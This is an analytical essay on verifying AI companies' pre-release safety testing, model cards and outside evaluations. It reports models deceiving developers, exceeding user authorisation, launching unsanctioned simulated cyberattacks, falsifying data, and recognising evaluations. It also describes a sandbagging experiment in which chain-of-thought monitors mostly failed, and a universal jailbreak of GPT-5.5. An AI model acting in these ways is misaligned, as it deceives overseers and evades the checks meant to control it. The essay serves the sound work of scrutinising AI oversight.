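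More encouragingly, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and published four lapses, including the three-day delay in testing. It had also replaced the specified autonomy tests with others that it considered better, without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

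The missing test methods matter most for safety, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and noted that its internal Capability Report had already disclosed the limitation. The reviewers therefore knew what the tests lacked, and the company told outsiders later.

Anthropic deserves credit for looking for lapses and publishing them. But it judged that all of them posed minimal risk, and in three of the four cases it responded partly by changing or clarifying the rule. For example, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Its reason was that rushing tests makes them worse, which is hard to dispute after GPT-4o. Nobody independent confirmed that there were only four lapses, though, and Anthropic concluded that it needed to get better at tracking its compliance.

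### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

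Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a sacrifice for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that observers expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, but thinks this is unlikely to be the full explanation because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

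It was also the second such decision in two months. Alongside its pauses in August, OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the original Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). These two cases count against the claim that internal review never stops anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) advised readers to assume that OpenAI would do "whatever leadership wants", and doubted that the SAG, the board's committee or the board itself could successfully object.

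The shelving doesn't refute that prediction, however. Jain announced the decision on behalf of the company, and the press accounts do not attribute it to the SAG. Perhaps the group recommended against release and leadership accepted its advice. It is equally possible that Jain's own team set the standard and the model never reached the recommendation stage, or that the chief executive needed no persuading. Any of these would reflect well on OpenAI's conduct that month. But a sign-off body is really tested when leadership wants to go ahead and the reviewers say no, and no public evidence shows that this happened here.

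Outsiders can't compare the decision with OpenAI's other approvals either. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the newer model, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson says it created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But the institute's Robert Kirk noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

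The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI's bar for release lies between the two models, and GPT-6.1 Astra did do worse on OpenAI's own tests. But outsiders could confirm this only if OpenAI published the bar and the scores. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

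OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and tested it internally when it decided in September not to release the model. That decision does not show whether its safeguards were adequate during the earlier work. Jackson reports that OpenAI intends to build future versions on the same base model.

### Whether approval can vouch for itself

A sign-off body's approval is only indirect evidence that the safeguards were in place. An outsider who relies on it has to trust the staff who wrote the reports, the reviewers who read them and the spokesperson who relays the result, all of whom work for a company that gains from an early release. At OpenAI, the executives who make the decision also appoint the reviewers and decide whether to adopt changes to the framework that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends.

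Internal reviewers may be too lenient even when they act in good faith. Those who have worked on a model for months may share their colleagues' confidence in it, and those who know the launch date may be less willing to ask for another test. OpenAI also tells its Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable management, but it gives outsiders another reason to want a second opinion.

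Defenders of internal approval can reply that only insiders have the access and speed to do the job. OpenAI's staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and they can examine partly trained models, monitoring logs and security arrangements. Giving a large outside body the same access could create a risk of theft. Outside review could also be too slow. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, and its framework has a fast track for urgent SAG reviews. If a model starts attacking other companies' computers during training, someone inside the company needs to be able to stop the run immediately.

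This reply is convincing about who should make the first decision, and perhaps about who should be able to stop a run at once. It is a much weaker argument against outside checks, because an outsider can examine a dated record weeks later without touching the model's weights or delaying an urgent decision. Barez asks for a way to determine how such decisions were made, along with independent oversight. Jackson goes much further and wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A government would need both access and speed to do that, so the reply is a serious objection to Jackson's proposal, but it barely applies to Barez's request for a way to determine how decisions were made.

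*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes adding people from outside the company to the SAG, which currently may seek independent expert opinions but doesn't have to. The company would keep control of approval, since one or two outside members would not outvote the rest and leadership could still overrule the whole group. But the outside members would know whether the group had met before a launch and what it had recommended.

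As an easier step, OpenAI could publish the dates on which staff submitted the Capabilities Report for each major model, the SAG made its recommendation, and leadership decided, and say whether the decision followed the recommendation. This would give little help to attackers or competitors. In February 2026, the dates would have shown whether the SAG ruled on GPT-5.3-Codex before the release or only after the complaint.

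## Safety reports published after release

Outsiders can read a company's system card, which is written for publication, but not the reports that go to its internal reviewers. Some companies call the system card a model card. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), "model card" is the older term and strictly refers to the model alone, without the product around it, but in practice documents under either name often cover both.

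If a card comes out on the day of release, readers know that the company had finished the reported tests by then, unless the company is lying. If the card comes out three weeks later, they can't tell whether the company finished the tests before or after release.

### What a card can date

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025, updated 9 May) begins with the model's inputs and outputs, training data and training hardware. It then gives scores in mathematics, coding and other skills, followed by the model's intended uses and known limitations. The safety material comes last and includes automated tests for harmful content, a list of safeguards, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities under Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

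Only three kinds of detail in a safety report published after release help establish whether things happened in the right order: the version tested, the dates of the tests, and the safeguards active at launch. Google clearly identifies the version, reporting separate results for two versions labelled 03-25 and 05-06 and acknowledging where it did not repeat a test. It reran only some of its cybersecurity tests on the May version, and none of its tests for weapons, AI research or deceptive behaviour, because it judged that the March results still applied. Readers may disagree with that decision, but they know which tests Google repeated.

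Google is much less clear about dates. It gives the performance scores "as of May 2025" but doesn't date the safety results or the safeguards it lists. Some safeguards, such as filtering the training data, are part of making the model, so Google must have applied them before release. But the list also includes filters in the products that use the model, which Google could have switched on at any time.

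### Three ways to be late

People who complain that a safety report was late may suspect any of three failings. Suppose three companies each release a model on 1 June and publish its safety report on 22 June.

| What went wrong | Company finishes testing the model | Company switches on safeguards | Company publishes the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards were late | 25 May | 10 June | 22 June |
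| The tests were late | 15 June | 28 May | 22 June |
| Only the publication was late | 25 May | 28 May | 22 June |

The company that added its safeguards late exposed the public to a risk it already knew about. The company that ran its tests late may not have exposed anyone, since its safeguards were running, but it was relying on luck because it didn't know whether they were enough. The company that only published late had done its safety work on time. Its failing was that it kept everyone else from checking that work for three weeks.

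All three could truthfully publish the same report, so an outsider who has only the report and the release date can't tell the companies apart.

Anyone can check some safeguards on launch day by sending the model dangerous requests and seeing whether it refuses, which may expose a missing filter or poor refusal training. But users can't see whether the company is monitoring accounts or has protected the weights against theft, and they can't tell from using the model when the company tested it.

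### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with the word "Experimental" in its name. According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, anyone could use it for free, and it was arguably the most capable model then available. PauseAI is a campaign group, but other sources confirm most of the timeline's dates. Google published no safety results with the model. The newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

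Under the White House commitments of July 2023, Google had promised to publish a report on every significant public release more powerful than the industry's current frontier, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) concluded that this promise almost certainly applied to the model, because Google was advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google had also agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments.

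None of the passages the critics quote contains a deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still met the literal terms of its promises. But a report is much less useful to people who have already been using the model for weeks.

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release, "including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report would follow. The next day, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

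If the spokesperson's statement is true, the charge that Google hadn't tested the model is wrong. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Her comparison is a good objection to testing late, but it doesn't apply to a company that tested on time and published late.

The "experimental" label explains only the missing card, and it does so poorly, because Google was offering the model to the whole public and the label didn't stop anyone from seeking its help with a cyberattack. On 16 April Google began offering a "Preview", which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. Google later confirmed the overlap in a footnote to the May card, where it renamed the model it had previously called "Preview" as "Experimental (03-25)".

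Google published the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as the details of red-teaming. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that he thought Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by the time it published the card. He thought it was also possible that Google had finished but had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model was available to all its users.

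Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It promised a fuller technical report when the finished models became generally available, and said it would publish one such report per model family.

#### Which tests came before the release

The public evidence favours Bankston's second explanation for some of Google's tests. The spokesperson named two kinds of test. Google runs development evaluations throughout training. Assurance evaluations are run by staff outside the team that builds the model, who keep their test questions from that team. Google states in the card that DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. If so, those results must have existed before 25 March.

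Google's spokesperson did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities on 2 April, but used the word "including", so the list may not have been complete. In the May card, Google wrote that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" its capability thresholds.

Google can reason this way because it sets each alert level well below the corresponding capability threshold. If a model stays under the alert level, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the threshold. It also tests when it sees an exceptional jump in ability. Google might therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the older model's results and finished the new tests afterwards. The model card is consistent with this, but also with Google having finished all the new tests by 25 March.

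The new tests found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for "Cyber Uplift 1", one of Google's two cybersecurity thresholds. It had not reached the threshold itself, so Google was not obliged to have further safeguards in place, but the result did call for a response plan, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. The timing matters because Google's council could take the result into account only if Google learned of it before the release. If Google learned of it in April, the public had already been using a model that was closer to the threshold than Google had known.

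In May, Google wrote that it was "putting in place" the response plan. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the fuller technical report released in late June, uses the same words. Neither passage gives a date for the alert or for any step in the plan.

#### The fuller report and the lawmakers' letter

The June report seems to have been less late than critics thought. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, writes that it appeared months after the full version of the model. But the report covers versions up to one labelled 06-17. The label 03-25 matches the date of the first release, so 06-17 presumably means 17 June. In that case, Google published the report within two weeks of the latest version it covers, though three months after the model's first release. For the May update, Google published a revised card three days after the date in the version's label.

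Even the long report leaves some doubt about which version Google tested. In the text, Google concludes that the model "up to version 06-17" reached none of its thresholds, but the table of results covers versions "up to version 06-05". Small differences between versions can matter. On what appears to be the same set of 48 cybersecurity challenges, the March version solved 21, the May version 22 and the version in the June table 27, so someone relying on the March result in June would have underestimated the model.

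On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that PauseAI published. They objected to the delay in publishing Gemini 2.5's safety report, to the lack of detail in its first model card, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. A spokesperson replied that Google was fulfilling its public commitments, such as those made at the Seoul summit, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks by the institute and other outside testers.

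That reply confirmed the institute's involvement, which Google had not done when Fortune asked in April. It did not say when the institute had tested the model.

PauseAI bases its case against Google on two of the Seoul commitments. The first was to assess risks before deploying a model. PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of this commitment because the first report came almost a month after release. But the delay doesn't show that Google broke the commitment, since a company can assess a model on time and publish the assessment late. PauseAI has a much stronger case on the second commitment, which was to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to its card on 28 April, but it did not name them there or in the technical reports that followed, up to June.

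The lawmakers made demands that would help with future disputes. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, which would rule out the excuse that a release was "experimental". They also asked for safety reports on a set timeline, and for the names of all outside testers with the exact dates of testing. The timeline alone would fix only late publication. The testing dates would show whether the outside tests came before release, but outsiders would also need the dates of Google's own tests and safeguards.

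### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

In 2025, OpenAI, like Google, published a safety report after release. It launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, early in the year, and Nolan and Kahn report that the system card followed weeks later. Transformer adds that OpenAI supplied some information about its safety testing on request. OpenAI therefore seems to have had some results it could have published sooner, though it may still have been running other tests at launch.

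In April 2025, OpenAI decided not to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a safety report on those two models.

This argument has some merit, because if OpenAI had tested a stronger model and found it below the High threshold, a weaker one would probably be below it too. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular dangerous task. Outsiders also can't learn anything from the argument about GPT-4.1's own safeguards, which OpenAI might have trained differently. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the level that would have blocked release. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much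 closer GPT-4.1 came to that level.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. For weeks, users had a frontier model without a card, as they had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the delay alone can't show whether xAI had tested Grok 4 late or only published late.

### How common late reports are

The largest count so far covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety test results that it could match to a specific model. It found them for 31 models, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available at or before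 launch.

The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the company had apparently disclosed something about safety, but no results for a particular model.

These figures are low enough that the exact method hardly matters, but they do not show that Chinese companies skip safety tests, because, as the report notes, the companies could have tested in private. The total also includes models from years when hardly anyone published a system card. The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so most can't have been frontier models. A count limited to each company's strongest model of the year would be fairer, and would probably give a higher percentage.

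Nine of the 31 releases had results published by launch. So even when these companies published results for a model, they usually did so too late for anyone to read them before using it. The delay matters more when a company publishes a model's weights, as several of these companies do, because it can't recall them.

SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so we can't tell from its count whether American ones do better. The nearest comparison is in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which covers whether cards exist but not when they were published. It reports a manual check of the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Several of the most popular, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public card. Of the generators with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and this kind of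 material. The paper warns against taking missing documents as a sign of missing safeguards.

A company that publishes a model card for every new model name can still leave out large updates that keep the old name, as Google did with its Deep Think update in February 2026.

The quality of what companies do publish is also poor. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the published information left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the outsider gave these settings in 16.6% of cases and the developer in none. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had published a result.

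Most of these are ordinary tests of ability, so the figures may not hold for safety tests. But they suggest that an outsider who doubts a company's result will rarely find another result to compare it with. Reuel and colleagues propose a reporting standard that includes the version tested and the timeline from test to publication. If Google had followed this standard in April 2025, much of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been unnecessary.

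### Whether the report has to come with the release

There is a reasonable case that the publication date doesn't matter much. Tests and safeguards, not the system card, stop people from building weapons, and they work just as well if the company describes them three weeks later. A good card takes time to write, and a company that must publish on launch day may publish a hasty one. Google said in its May card that it was putting speed first and was still improving its tests. A strict deadline might also discourage testing, since the company would have to write up every additional test before launch.

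This argument works if outsiders already have good reason to trust the company. The newsletter Transformer took the opposing view in March 2025, when Google had published nothing, writing that "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". It argued that transparency is the only way to enforce good practice where companies regulate themselves. That is too strong, because outside testers, auditors and employees can also expose a company that skips its tests. But most people can read a system card, while few have access to any of those sources.

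Readers have also learned of real problems from published cards. The public knows that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's own limit on dishonesty only because xAI reported it in the model card. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with what OpenAI disclosed in its system card. Both companies would have faced less criticism if they had published less, so the company with the most visible lapses may not be the worst one.

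The objection about time is weaker than it looks. If Google's council really used the assurance results to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro, someone had already put them in a form the council could read. On 25 March, Google needed to publish only a single page listing the version tested, the date each set of tests ended and the safeguards running at launch. The full report could have followed. Google could also have listed any tests still running, which would have been embarrassing but would have let users decide whether to wait.

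Another advantage of publishing at launch is that the company can't finish the tests afterwards and let readers assume they came first, so a deadline for the report is also a deadline for the tests. The case for publishing at least a short report with the release is much stronger than the case against it. Some laws now set deadlines for such reports.

Even a system card published on time can describe safeguards that the company has planned but not yet switched on. It may also come out after the model has already undergone further training and been used internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers adding a section on internal use to system cards, which would be convenient for developers. But a company may use a model for its own AI research for months without that work contributing to any particular release, and a report tied to releases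 might never mention it. The paper's alternative is a separate report that the company publishes at regular intervals, whether or not it has released anything.

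## Outside testers' access before launch

System cards are the developers' own accounts of their tests. Companies sometimes also grant pre-release access, which lets outside organisations test a model while the company can still delay the launch.

Two of the main testers are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how much work AI models can do without human help. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for models that deceive their users or developers. None of these testers can force a company to give them access. The company decides which version of a model they get, for how long and on what terms.

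### What the testers receive

A company usually gives testers a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in training. It also chooses which safeguards to leave on. Testers who are trying to find out how dangerous a model could be want few safeguards, because a refusal hides whether the model knew the answer. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But a tester who gets only such a model cannot tell whether the safeguards work, or even whether they exist yet.

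In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra, a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses, and two configurations with safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

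The time testers get varies from days to weeks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Earlier that year, METR had about a week with a GPT-4.5 checkpoint. Apollo had three days with Astra.

Testers also need to see more than an ordinary user does. On two of its three days of testing, Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Apollo had never had this access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of its results with an older model's. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which made it easier to look for weak points.

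Better access can reduce a tester's independence. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the GPT-5 evaluation, its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to its other reports. For Astra, OpenAI summarised the testers' findings, including several unflattering ones, in its own system card. CAISI can test in classified environments, so the public may never see some of its results.

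| Tester and model | Access before release | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 (2025) | Four weeks | No assessment of alignment, misuse or help with weapons |
| UK institute, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Length not published; safeguards on | Could not verify the final safeguards |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Three days, two with visible reasoning | Low rates of bad behaviour are not substantial evidence |
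| UK institute, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | "Limited" time | Did not finish its tests of how well monitors can oversee the model as it acts |

### What a test says about the order

A dated report from an independent tester is good evidence that a particular version of a model existed on that date, had certain safeguards and behaved in a certain way. For example, if the UK institute attacks a filter in May, the company must have built it by then.

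It is much harder to show that the company released the same system that was tested. Training may continue after the test, and engineers may adjust a filter on the morning of the launch. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, but only OpenAI could know how representative it was. The UK institute could not say whether a problem in its tests would recur after release. In its long simulated cyberattacks, the interface failed to supply up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning, and the institute warned that monitoring based on those summaries could suffer if the same thing happened after release.

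A test shortly before release also comes too late to check whether safeguards were in place before training and internal use. METR tried to assess whether modest further development could make GPT-5 dangerous, since some serious risks arise before release. It called this a first step and wrote that developers would ideally do such an evaluation before or during training and adapt it to their training plans. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 provide no evidence about the safeguards OpenAI had in place when its staff first used the model.

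METR's evaluation of GPT-5 did not cover misuse, including help with biological or chemical weapons. A company could truthfully announce that METR had tested its model before release even if no outsider had checked the safeguards against misuse that the company's framework required.

### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that the UK institute had found the model to be the world's most capable on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute thought would take an expert 20 hours. Anthropic had not released a similarly capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. OpenAI instead relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from everyone except vetted users, so the case for releasing GPT-5.5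 depended heavily on whether those safeguards worked.

The institute tested them and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said that it had then addressed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But the institute could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

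The institute's work is good evidence that OpenAI had safeguards running before the launch and that they were not yet adequate, but it is not evidence about the repaired version. For the repaired version, the public has OpenAI's account of what its external red-teamers found. Transformer concluded that "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's word", which is slightly unfair to those red-teamers, but OpenAI ran the campaigns and relayed the result. Blocking every verified jailbreak is also a limited achievement, because a new filter may stop the known attacks and still fail against an untried variation.

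The institute could have checked the repair without another full round of testing. It could have replayed its own jailbreak and some variations against the final configuration, which should take less time than discovering the jailbreak did. OpenAI could reasonably object that outside testing would never end if every repair required a full round, and a company that expected a delay for each flaw might also become less willing to let good testers in. If even a replay would have delayed the launch, OpenAI could have let the institute run it on launch day and publish the result.

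### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the UK institute

In August 2025, after British lawmakers complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after releasing it. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

Google has not shown that any outsider tested the model before the public could use it. Some critics guessed that if the British government did not get the model early, probably nobody did. But Google might have found it easier to arrange confidential access with a private company than with a government, and TIME's account leaves unclear when the private testers started.

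It is less clear whether Google broke a promise. The Seoul commitment on assessing risks asked companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by "their home governments". Google can argue that this wording lets the company decide the timing, and that its home government is the US, not the UK. The critics have the better argument about the commitment's purpose. The UK institute exists largely to find dangerous abilities in models before the public can use them. If it had found one in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could only have withdrawn or restricted a model that people were already using.

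The late access also removed one way of confirming that Google's own tests had come before the release.

### The reported cuts in testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists more than six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and less than a week for o3. One tester told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important". Another said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

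OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times also reported criticism of OpenAI for testing earlier checkpoints rather than the final models. OpenAI said the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models.

The headline comparison probably exaggerates the change. The six months for GPT-4 cover all of OpenAI's safety work before release, while the figure for o3 is the time that some testers had. Automation can also save weeks when the test is a long list of questions with known answers. It helps less when a person has to invent an attack or work out why a model behaved strangely. METR, which tested o3 that month, noted that its testing was done in a relatively short time.

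The value of a short test depends on its result. The institute found a serious flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and another six months of testing would not have made that finding more valid. But finding nothing in six hours would have been weak evidence that the safeguards were sound. Companies usually want to cite tests that found nothing, so they are the ones who need longer tests.

OpenAI gave METR four weeks to test GPT-5, but more than a year later it gave Apollo only three days to test Astra, a more dangerous model.

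### Agreements with governments

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

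The agreements provide for testing before and after release. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period, a rule about which version the companies must supply, or a commitment to publish results. It says the aim is "driving voluntary product improvements". A voluntary approach may be a sensible way to get companies to fix things, since they are likely to share more with an agency that can't punish them, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. A reader who learns that CAISI has tested a model doesn't know whether the tests covered the safeguards, or whether the company fixed the problems CAISI found.

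Britain's institute also depends on companies' cooperation. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but these are statements of intent and don't legally oblige anyone to hand over a model before launch.

#### The American review of cyber risks

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of powerful new models. Companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before they release it more widely, Scientific American reported. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, specifies that the 30 days come before the developer gives other "trusted partners" early access. An earlier draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

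On BGR's reading, the review therefore comes before even a limited preview. But 30 days is a maximum, so it limits how long companies wait without guaranteeing the government's testers even a week.

The review covers only some models. Under the order, agencies had until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Trump also specified that the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by NOTUS. So a company can decline the review and still release its model.

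Officials said at the start of August that they had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). They did not publish it. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Axios found that even companies briefed that week did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

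By then the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption. Outsiders cannot properly assess these allegations without the text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order, objects more generally to accepting what AI produces "entirely on the basis of institutional faith".

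The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to do well on them. But officials could publish which models they reviewed, when each one arrived and which version they tested without revealing any questions. Until they do, an outsider can't tell whether a particular model was reviewed.

### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

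In August, OpenAI promised to have "relevant government agencies" and selected AI safety organisations test Astra. It also promised to recommend security controls to these testers, because its own tests had led to the attack on Hugging Face weeks earlier.

The UK institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions outside its task, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's own test of a similar situation had found no attacks, so the institute discovered something that OpenAI's test had missed. However, Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, which complicates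 the result.

The security lab Irregular found weaker attack abilities in Astra than OpenAI's own experts did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts did. In their tests, Astra broke into the official version of a widely used browser after 41 hours of work in total and gained control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The results may differ because the two groups used different targets, tools or amounts of time. Irregular's result alone would have made a weaker case for calling Astra Critical, and a company that wanted a lower rating could have cited it.

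In one simulated research task that Apollo ran, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra mentioned in 41.1% of samples that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short time Apollo had, it said the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

A model might also hide its abilities from testers. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra hid anything from Irregular or SecureBio. But if Astra had hidden its abilities, testers with a few days and partial access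 to its reasoning would have had little chance of noticing.

The main part of the system card has results from only one government tester, the UK institute. CAISI's work is often confidential, so it may have tested Astra too. OpenAI gives the length of Apollo's access but no start or end date for any of the outside tests, so readers can't tell which of OpenAI's August changes to its safeguards came before each test.

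The timing of outside tests matters most for jailbreaks. The four private red-teaming companies, which OpenAI does not name, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI does not say whether the four companies tested before or after it added these protections, so their result may not apply to the safeguards running at release.

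## Safeguards during training and internal use

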